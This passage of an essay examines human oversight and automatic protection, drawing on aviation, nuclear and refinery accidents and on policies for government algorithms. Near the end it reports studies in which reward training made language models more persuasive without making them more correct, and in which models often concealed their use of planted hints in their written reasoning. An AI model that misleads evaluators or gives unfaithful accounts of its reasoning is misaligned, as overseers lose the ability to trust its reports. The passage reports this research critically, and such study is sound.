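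The designers ranked avoiding a collision third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, so the system waits until about a second and a half before it is too late. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then. The pilot can also override it. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. Because it takes almost no control from a pilot who is paying attention, even people who want a human to have the final say have little reason to object to it.

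### The collision at Überlingen

Sometimes a person and a machine give a crew opposite orders, and the crew needs to know in advance which to follow. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate to order one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

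On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, who was working two positions alone, noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb, while the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew kept descending when the controller repeated his instruction. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

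Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS orders would have been adequate alone. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered, and his radar picture updated only every few seconds, whereas the TCAS units measured the distance between the aircraft about once a second and coordinated with each other. A crew that overrides TCAS also undoes the other crew's manoeuvre, which depends on both crews following their orders.

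The rules in 2002 were ambiguous about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft had narrowly missed each other after the same kind of conflict, and Japan had asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to clarify which order took priority. After Überlingen the organisation stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its orders if one aircraft does not comply.

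Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that departing from the rules can be safer than following them, particularly in situations the rules did not anticipate. That may be true of a crew acting alone. But when two crews have half a minute to act and cannot consult each other, each needs to be able to predict what the other will do, and letting crews depart from the rules makes this harder.

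### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its computerised protections suddenly pushed the nose down in response to a danger that did not exist. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

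The A330 has three units that supply air data, including the angle of attack, to three primary flight computers. The computers compared all three readings but normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed sharply from the median, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. These rules could handle a single false spike, a steady drift or a reading that jumped to a wrong value and stayed there.

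The computers could not handle two short spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The first spike started the 1.2-second period but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. The second was present when the period ended, when the computers treated the next readings as valid. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the false reading was 50.6, so the average was about 26 degrees. In response, the stall protection moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees. Another mechanism, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 more.

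The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but the ATSB calculated in its final report that this had no influence on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft fell about 150 feet before it responded and 690 feet in all. Less than three minutes later the computers pushed the nose down again, less severely, and the sidestick had no influence for about 2.8 seconds.

Two of the three data units worked normally throughout. After the first pitch-down, the control system removed the first computer from control of the elevators. But the second computer used the same rules and received the same false data, and it was in charge when the nose dropped again. If the computers had used the median of the three readings, one faulty unit could not have moved the result far from 2.3 degrees. However, averaging a sensor on the left of the aircraft with one on the right is useful because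 it evens out the effect of flying slightly sideways.

Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, none of which revealed the flaw. Its engineers had judged it extremely improbable that two units would give similar false readings at once, but had not fully considered frequent spikes from a single unit. Investigators never established what made the unit produce the spikes, although they found that it had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another.

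Airbus's first remedy relied on pilots. Eight days after the accident, it told crews to switch off the relevant parts of a data unit if a particular fault message appeared. ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) describes the software that followed. Airbus removed the 1.2-second period, added checks on whether the three readings agreed, and made the computers reject a unit whose readings oscillated. Qantas had installed the software on all its A330s by November 2009. Until then, for about a year, its pilots had to guard against a fault in a system meant to protect against pilot error.

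The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours, and nobody died. The design had also limited the danger near the ground. Below 500 feet the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computers would already have rejected a unit whose spike lasted that long. The flaw therefore rarely caused harm, but accident records cannot show how much harm the protections prevented, because they do not include stalls that were avoided. A fair comparison would need an estimate of how often pilots would have stalled without the protections.

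### Wrong, strong and silent

Sidney Dekker and David Woods describe this kind of danger in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). Automation is wrong when its model of the world does not match the actual world, strong when it has the authority to act on that model anyway, and silent when it gives people little sign that there is a problem. Their main examples are the two 737 MAX accidents. Woods applies the concern to AI agents in *When AI agents misbehave* (2025) and traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned about literal-minded machines in 1950. He expects more capable software to do more damage when it misbehaves.

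On Flight 72 the computers had an incorrect value for the angle of attack, and they made the captain's sidestick useless for nearly two seconds. The crew received many cautions and warnings, including false warnings of a stall and excessive speed, but none of the caution messages before the first pitch-down indicated a problem with the flight controls.

The objection applies to automatic protection in general. A protective device has to be strong to prevent an accident, and adding a second device to guard against the first adds another thing that can be wrong. Hollnagel and Dekker add that most systems work only because people keep making up for what the designers failed to foresee. They cite anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a monitoring system before each heart operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. A machine that prevented every departure from its designers' expectations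 would have stopped the teams from doing this.

Engineers can reply that they know how to make protection less likely to be wrong. They can keep it independent of the system it protects, so that one fault does not disable both, install several copies, and test them regularly. The benefit is possible to estimate. If a protective channel develops hidden faults at a rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of τ, then the probability that it fails when needed is roughly

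λτ / 2

With one hidden fault in 50 years, the channel fails about once in 100 demands if it is tested every year and about once in 400 if it is tested every three months. If engineers keep the yearly test but install three channels and let any two of them trigger the shutdown, the probability of failure becomes roughly (λτ)², or once in 2,500 demands. A single faulty channel then can't block a necessary shutdown or cause an unnecessary one.

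This assumes that the channels fail independently. If 5% of the faults affect all three at once, for instance because they run the same flawed software, the system fails about once in 1,200 demands, and the shared faults cause more than half of those failures. A fourth channel of the same design would prevent few of them. Flight 72 was a failure of this kind, since the aircraft's three computers all used the same rules for deciding which of its three sensors' readings to use. Different software in each computer would have helped only if its designers had not made the same oversight.

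The reply is therefore good against faulty parts but weaker against faulty assumptions. Dekker and Woods reason from accidents, which show how protection goes wrong but not how often. Bainbridge's conclusion still holds despite their objection for failures that take only seconds, because a person who cannot act in time cannot replace a protection that is occasionally wrong. But their objection strengthens her demand that automation fail obviously. It is also a reason to let a person switch off a protection that is acting on false data, as Airbus did after the accident.

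Testing also depends on the people who do it. In December 2005 petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, when the gauge stuck and the operators' screens stopped showing the rise. A separate switch should then have cut off the flow. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position after a test. The contractors who maintained the switch had not fitted the padlock because they did not understand what it was for, and the switch did not work. The tank overflowed and the petrol vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

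## The view that controls depend on the organisation around them

The Buncefield depot had an automatic cut-off designed to prevent the kind of overfilling that happened, but it failed because the contractors who maintained it did not know what its padlock was for. People who hold the third view see this as a common way for controls to fail. They argue that a button or valve constrains a system only if an organisation has settled who may use it, on what evidence, and who answers for the result.

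### Who may stop it, and on what evidence

Perez distinguishes four dimensions of any stop. Technical affordances are what people can physically halt, from where, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority is who may order a halt, and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a halt, and epistemic standing is whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence.

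An escalator's emergency stop is easy to use because anyone may press it, and a bystander who can see a trapped rider needs no expertise. In a refinery, the worker who smells gas may have no authority to shut down the unit, while the operator who has that authority may be looking at normal readings. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, a new state rule changed who could stop a unit without adding any physical controls. It required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

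Perez found an older example in the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway. If a train stopped unexpectedly, the guard at the rear had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail, without needing permission. A charge by itself only made a bang, but under the rules any driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The driver did not have to judge whether the danger was real. Everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including gatekeepers, had to carry the charges on duty.

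Perez criticises the AI Act for requiring a stop button without settling these organisational questions. His coding of AI incidents suggests that this omission matters most for informational, economic and societal harms, where someone often had the means to intervene but no clear authority to do so.

### What the person is there to do

Many governments allow officials to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined what these policies expect of that person. He collected 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about two contested kinds of American risk score, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare. He found them by searching for recent legislation, reading academic and news coverage, and tracking down manuals and court cases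 for the risk scores. He then sorted the documents by the principle each one emphasised.

Twenty rules restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer. An agency can get round such a rule by adding an official who approves everything.

Another 14 stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. Green cites evidence that people use this discretion badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

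The remaining seven require "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green found little evidence that meeting these requirements improves decisions. Explanations can backfire, as they did with the clinicians choosing antidepressants, and in another experiment, showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

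Green's conclusion that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect goes a little further than his evidence. The documents are not a random sample, and he chose the risk scores because they were controversial. He also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff caught many of their tool's errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and point to a design that seems to help. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a known probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this gave more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely. Green's policy argument still holds because it depends only on the weaker claim that governments rely on overseers without first checking that they can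 do the job.

Even a good overseer may not be able to make up for a bad system. According to Green, Detroit's police chief admitted that the city's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct matches and rejects 90% of the wrong ones, which would be better than most people manage. Out of 1,000 matches, the reviewer accepts 36 of the 40 correct ones and 96 of the 960 wrong ones. Nearly three-quarters of the accepted matches are therefore wrong, and the police can fix this only by improving the system or giving it up.

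Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, explain why lawmakers keep making this mistake. Lawmakers notice that machines are better at some things and people at others, so they put a person next to the machine and expect the strengths of both. The three law professors call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers once used to divide work between them. But a person and a machine together have problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias.

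Their remedy starts with laws that specify what the person is there to do. They list nine possible roles: correcting errors, coping with emergencies, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects, bearing responsibility, standing in for human values, slowing the process down, preserving a human job, and connecting the system with its users.

These roles call for different working conditions. Someone meant to slow a process down needs time, while someone handling emergencies needs a control within reach and practice in using it. An official who listens to a benefits claimant may protect the claimant's dignity but be unable to find the error in the calculation. If the law requires only "a human", the agency can fill just the cheapest role and let the public assume it has filled the others.

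Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, and cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where this has worked. They disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms and take no position on which decisions to automate.

### Who takes the blame

Bearing responsibility is the role most open to abuse, because an organisation can give it to someone who has no real control. Laux called such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term that Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense.

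Elish's main example from industry is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. The presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse when they cut the cooling, but she says the control room's design gave them a misleading water reading. Managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a recurring blockage and encouraged workers to cut corners on valve tests. The commission knew much of this and recommended better control rooms, yet the operators remained the best-known cause.

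Official rules can influence who is blamed for an accident before it happens. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation. Under the certification standard that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The confused crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Since the autopilot had done what its certificate required, only the crew were left to blame. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

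Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was patients' complaints of pain, and months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault before the story broke. Elish infers that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form just after a well-publicised accident in which the operator could see some sign of trouble. She bases this on a handful of cases, which show how blame can fall on the wrong person but not how often it does. She is writing about public opinion, mainly in the United States, rather than court decisions.

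In a more recent case, Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. According to Green, the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief and the companies had chosen to use a system known to have low accuracy on Black faces in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

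This matters for control as well as fairness. A company or police department that can blame its operator has less reason to pay for a better display or withdraw a bad system, so the next operator faces the same problem. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) notes that failures are often beyond the person's control. It proposes that British and EU law recognise how effective different arrangements are and assign responsibility accordingly, without scapegoating the nearest person.

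### Reasons and responsibility

The theory of meaningful human control is an attempt to define, in general terms, when people control a system closely enough to answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where, Green observes, it won wide support without agreement on its meaning. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, adapted from an account of free will based on whether a person's actions respond to reasons and whether the person takes ownership of them.

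The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The agency runs the benefits program to pay everyone who is eligible. When the program cuts off an eligible claimant because it has another man's wages on file, it fails to track the agency's reason.

The tracing condition requires that, for anything the system does, at least one person involved in designing or operating it understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The benefits program fails this condition too if the caseworker does not know how it matches wages to claimants and the contractor who wrote it thinks wrongful decisions are the agency's responsibility.

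Neither condition requires anyone to press a button. The F-16's collision-avoidance system acts without asking the pilot, but it serves the pilot's interest in staying alive, and its engineers understood its limits and decided what it should prioritise. A soldier who fires whenever a screen displays "target" presses the button every time but may have no meaningful control, because he cannot tell whether the machine is responding to anything that would justify firing.

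Tracking does not specify whose reasons are relevant. A claimant wants to be paid in time to make rent, while a finance ministry may want the program to err on the side of refusing claims. An engineer cannot settle this by improving the software. The theory also gives no way to measure how well a system tracks reasons, so two inspectors could apply it to the same program and disagree.

Tracing requires only one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. If an agency asked a junior official to sign a form accepting responsibility for a system, that official would fail the test without really understanding it. But someone could meet both conditions and still have no power to change the system, which would make them a moral crumple zone. The theory therefore needs rules about authority alongside it, and Perez's four dimensions are more useful for writing those rules.

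### Grounding the 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed a few minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A Lion Air 737 MAX had crashed the previous October with 189 people on board. In both cases a false sensor reading had set off MCAS.

China grounded the model on 11 March. European regulators and others followed on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the last of the main regulators to do so, on 13 March.

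The stop was technically simple because an airliner on the ground is safe, so the regulators only had to keep it there. The FAA allowed aircraft already in the air to complete their next planned landing.

The FAA also had the authority to act, because a federal statute lets it issue emergency orders that take effect immediately, without going to court. Its order covered only American airlines and airspace. Other regulators had to decide for themselves, which is why the model could still fly legally in Chicago on a day when it was banned in Shanghai.

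The regulators disagreed about how much evidence they needed to ground the aircraft. Two crashes of a new model within five months were enough for China. On 12 March the FAA still said that its review gave no basis for a grounding. It ordered one the next day, citing material from the wreckage and better satellite tracking data, which suggested that the two crashes might have had the same cause. Nobody had yet established the cause, and Perez presents the order as a clear example of an emergency halt on preliminary evidence.

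In November 2018 representatives of the American Airlines pilots' union met Boeing executives and pressed for urgent action on MCAS, but the executives resisted. The pilots had good reason to worry because they would have to fly the aircraft, but they had no power to ground the fleet and no formal way to make their concerns count as evidence. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so before the first crash a pilot could not have been the person the tracing condition requires, who understands the software and accepts responsibility for it.

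The FAA lifted the United States grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, and issued a directive requiring airlines to make specified changes to each aircraft "before further flight". New software made MCAS compare two sensors, act only once each time it detected a problem, and never push the nose down further than a pilot could counter by pulling on the column. Airlines also had to separate some wiring and test each aircraft's sensors, and pilots had to train in a simulator. European regulators approved the aircraft's return in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it two years later.

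The FAA had set no date for the aircraft's return, and it did not wait for the accident investigation, which Ethiopia did not finish until December 2022. An airline could fly the aircraft again once it had shown that it had made the changes. The FAA had followed the same pattern in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents and let each aircraft fly again only after an approved change to its battery system. The AI instruments that Perez surveyed contain no such sequence.

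A pilot with a perfect override could have saved one aircraft, but only a regulator or Boeing could make the whole fleet safer by changing the software. Boeing had already had more than four months to do so.

### Acting before the harm

The obvious objection is that 346 people had already died in the two crashes. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash came 132 days after the Lion Air crash. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing in December 2019.

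Perez acknowledges that this is typical. Courts and agencies mostly order a stop after somebody has been hurt, and they are least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than officials can gather evidence. The law can slow them further. In the United States, a workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the factory, because the secretary of labor has to ask a federal court for an order.

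An institution can also stop too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department withdrew it and issued another that had the same effect. Permits for deepwater drilling fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A mistaken moratorium can shut down much of an industry and so affect far more people than a mistaken override of one claimant's benefits decision.

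Defenders of this view reply that an institution can do most of its work before anything goes wrong, through measures that an overseer on shift cannot demand. European law on major chemical hazards requires governments to prohibit the use of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient, even if it has never had an accident. Before a reactor starts up, nuclear inspectors can insist that it have 30 minutes of automatic protection.

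Green proposes a similar check for government algorithms, which he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify its use in writing. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software, and Green suggests police facial recognition as one of them. If a decision depends on individual judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can do most of the decision-making. In mixed cases, people would keep deciding alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm helped them.

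Under Green's proposal, an agency that planned to rely on an overseer would have to show that the overseer could do the job. He suggests testing the arrangement first on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who would use it. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test. The agency would also have to keep monitoring the overseers after launch, for example by checking whether their overrides harmed people of one race more than others.

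The public or its elected representatives would then have to approve the agency's report. Green offers Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model for cities. Departments there need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology, and the council discusses each proposal at a public meeting. If the algorithm later caused harm, people could ask why the agency's leaders had adopted it, not only why a caseworker had missed the error.

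This proposal would answer many of the objections to human oversight, but Green holds it to a lower standard of evidence. He opposes relying on overseers without proof that they catch errors, yet he supports public review mainly by pointing to existing procedures. He does not show that councils or public comments catch faulty algorithms, and he concedes that getting the public to take part effectively is an unsolved problem.

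The 737 MAX had already been through an advance review, which ended with FAA certification in March 2017. The FAA left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and its officials did not fully understand how much more powerful MCAS had become during development. The changes the agency demanded in 2020 would have been possible in 2017, but by 2020 the FAA knew what to ask for, and Boeing could not sell the aircraft until it complied.

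## Can the person see what the system is doing?

Before the first 737 MAX crash, neither the FAA nor the pilots could use their authority over the aircraft against a fault they could not see. People who want a human to keep the final say usually treat this as a design problem, arguing that an overseer with the right readings and a clear explanation of what the system is doing will know when to override it. Supporters of automatic protection agree that designers can improve a bad display. But they think some systems move too fast, or do too much at once, for anyone to follow in real time, as Bainbridge argued about computers that make decisions faster than their operators can.

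In three well-documented accidents, trained operators had working controls but misunderstood the situation. For each, we can compare what the instruments showed with what was actually happening.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators normally carried heat away from the reactor, so the water around the core heated up and expanded. The pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 more than normal, and a relief valve opened to release some of it. The reactor shut itself down and the pressure dropped. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

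A light on the control panel was supposed to show the operators the state of this valve. According to the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, it showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The light was accurate as long as the valve responded to the signals, so the operators learned to trust it during normal operation. It was misleading only when the valve stuck and they needed to know its actual position.

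The President's Commission also found that the plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. So somebody had recognised that operators needed to know about this fault, but the indicator they were given could not detect it. A sensor on the valve itself would have detected it. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate substitute.

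The water level misled operators for a similar reason. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge, so operators judged how much water it held from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that regulates the pressure. This normally works, but with the relief valve at the top of the tank open, the falling pressure let water boil inside the reactor, and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The level in the tank rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

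Several signs together pointed to a leak: the pipe leading away from the relief valve was hot, water was collecting in the basement of the reactor building, radiation there was rising, and the pressure in the cooling system kept falling. But the pipe had been warm for weeks because of a smaller leak, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators had no specific training in what happens when the water around the core starts to boil. After about two hours and 22 minutes, they closed a second valve behind the one that had stuck. A supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift, and had not been relying on the light all night, suggested it.

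Accurate indicators did not always help either. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam generators were running. He did not notice two lights showing that a valve was closed on each of their pipes, blocking the water. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and open them.

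### Air France 447

Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice blocked its speed probes. As the autopilot disconnected, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flight computers could no longer rely on their speed readings, so they switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. The cockpit screen listed these consequences one after another but did not show their cause.

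One pilot correctly said almost at once that they had lost their airspeed readings. The other, who was flying, pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began. It sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

French investigators suggested several reasons. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show where to point the aircraft, had vanished and then reappeared with a nose-up command. The pilot may have mistaken the shaking of the stalling aircraft for a sign that it was flying too fast. He may also have shared the common belief that an Airbus cannot stall. Another alert, for leaving the assigned altitude, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning started. The investigators inferred these reasons from recordings because nobody survived.

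The warning then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The sensor that measures the angle of attack needs enough airflow to give a valid reading, so to prevent false alarms, the computers rejected that reading and silenced the warning if all the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. Flight 447 was now falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with the wing meeting the air at more than 40 degrees, and air entered the speed probes at such an angle that they read less than 60 knots. About half a minute later, the pilot lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again, and the warning came back. A pilot using the warning to decide which way to move the stick would therefore have raised the nose, when recovery required lowering it.

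The instruments showed enough to identify the stall. The nose was well above the horizon and the engines had been near full power, yet the aircraft was losing height fast. A pilot who put these readings together could have concluded that the wing was no longer producing enough lift. No display showed the angle of attack, which would have indicated the stall directly.

The stall warning's silence probably did not decide the outcome. It began as the captain came back from his rest, and the investigators thought it was almost certainly too late by then. It matters more that the pilots did not respond to the earlier warnings. In similar incidents, other crews had also treated the stall warning as false, and the investigators expected more crews to do the same. They suggested adding a visual signal to the sound, and a display to help pilots make sense of the warning.

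### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. As the operators tried to restore normal running, liquid kept flowing into a distillation column but could not leave because the outlet valve was shut. The control system showed the valve as open. The excess liquid went into the flare system, which burns off waste gas and is not built to carry much liquid. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

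The operators could have found the blockage by comparing the flow into the column with the flow out of it. If more goes in than comes out, the column must be filling, whatever the screen shows about the valve. But they would have had to collect the figures from separate screens. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists the lack of a process overview among the failings, along with so many alarms that the operators responded less effectively.

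By the usual count, two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each operator had needed only 30 seconds to read an alarm and decide what to do, the two could have dealt with 44. That would have left 231 that nobody had considered, and these might well have included a reading that could have saved the plant.

### Putting numbers on alarms

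Engineers responded to accidents like this by setting limits on alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), which represents companies that run industrial plants, published the guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009. Both treat an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that the operator has to respond to in time. A signal that requires no response should be recorded in a log instead.

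The limits on frequency follow from how long a response takes. If alarms arrive at an average rate λ and each takes a time s to deal with, the share of the operator's time they use up is

u = λ × s

If each alarm takes two minutes to handle, one alarm every ten minutes takes up 20% of the operator's time. One every two minutes takes up all of it, and at any higher rate a backlog grows for as long as alarms keep coming at that rate.

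Under EEMUA's guide, fewer than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely acceptable in steady operation, one every five minutes is manageable, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. The figures in ISA-18.2 are similar, where about 150 alarms per operator per day is comfortable and 300 is the most that is manageable. During a major upset, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes is manageable under EEMUA's guide, and more than 100 is definitely excessive. Alarms at Milford Haven came at a rate of 250 per ten minutes during those last 11 minutes.

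Plants also rank alarms by how serious the consequences are and how soon they will follow. The usual target is for about 5% of alarms to be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. If half of them are labeled high priority, the label no longer helps an operator decide which to answer first.

The defined action is the most demanding requirement. For every alarm, the plant has to record what might have caused it, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long they have. An entry for a flare drum might record that the drum is filling with liquid, the liquid will enter the flare pipe in about 15 minutes, and the operator should start the emptying pump and cut the flow into the unit. If the engineers find that the operator needs 20 minutes, they know before any accident that the alarm comes too late and the plant needs an earlier one or an automatic shutdown. IChemE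 draws similar lessons from Milford Haven, including that each alarm should have a documented response and that there should be no more alarms than the operator can monitor.

These numbers come mostly from surveys and operating experience, so the boundary between a manageable alarm rate and an excessive one is approximate. They also measure only the burden on the operator, not whether the information is true. A control room could meet every target and still have a light that shows the command sent to a valve as though it were the valve's position. Pressure to reduce the number of alarms can even lead a manager to delete the only one that would have revealed a leak.

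### Whether redesign helped

After Three Mile Island, American regulators required reactors to have a reliable indication of whether the relief valve was open. No experiment is needed to show that this is better than a light that shows only the command sent to the valve, but it is harder to show that an entirely new control room helps operators notice unexpected faults.

One of the better tests, published by Jamie Errington and colleagues in 2005, put operators from two ethylene plants at NOVA Chemicals, a Canadian company, through simulated faults. One plant had conventional screens, while the other had screens designed by an industry consortium to give an overview of the process, with muted colours so that abnormal readings stood out. Operators with the consortium's screens noticed the problem before the first alarm 48% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. They dealt with 96%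 of the faults successfully instead of 70%, and took about 11 minutes on average instead of 18.

This is good evidence for the first view, though the consortium was testing its own design, and the operators came from different plants, so the screens may not explain the whole difference. Even with the better screens, operators missed the early signs about half the time and had to wait for an alarm. The faults also developed over minutes, so the result does not show how much a display can help a pilot who has 46 seconds between the first sign of trouble and a stall warning.

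HSE also lists attempts to keep the Milford Haven unit running when it should have been shut down. A clearer screen might have made the danger more obvious, but it would not have changed what operators expected their managers to say about lost production.

### Explanations of AI outputs

A refinery operator can check a doubtful valve by comparing two flows. Someone who asks a language model a question often has no similar way to check the answer, so designers have tried to provide one by adding explanations. The experiment with clinicians choosing antidepressants is one reason to doubt that explanations work. Experiments published in 2025 found similar problems with language models.

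Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with the help of a language model, some of whose answers were wrong. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the model's answers, right or wrong, so they did not help people tell the difference. People relied less on wrong answers when the response linked to sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Designers can hardly count on wrong explanations to contradict themselves, but a source gives the reader something outside the model to check the answer against, much as a position sensor gives an operator a reading that does not depend on the command signal.

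Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve the answers. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's measured confidence, people's judgements improved. Wording can therefore help, provided the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to whether it is right.

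Training can make the problem worse. Developers commonly train language models by rewarding the answers that people rate highly. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared models before and after such training, using evaluators who had only a few minutes to check each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, so a developer who measured progress by the evaluators' approval would have seen an improvement. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 for computer programs.

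Even a detailed explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. In their written reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and have since been replaced, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But the result shows that a person who treats fluent reasoning as a record of what happened can be misled, as the operators were when they treated the light as a valve sensor.

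### Auditing, monitoring and steering an AI agent

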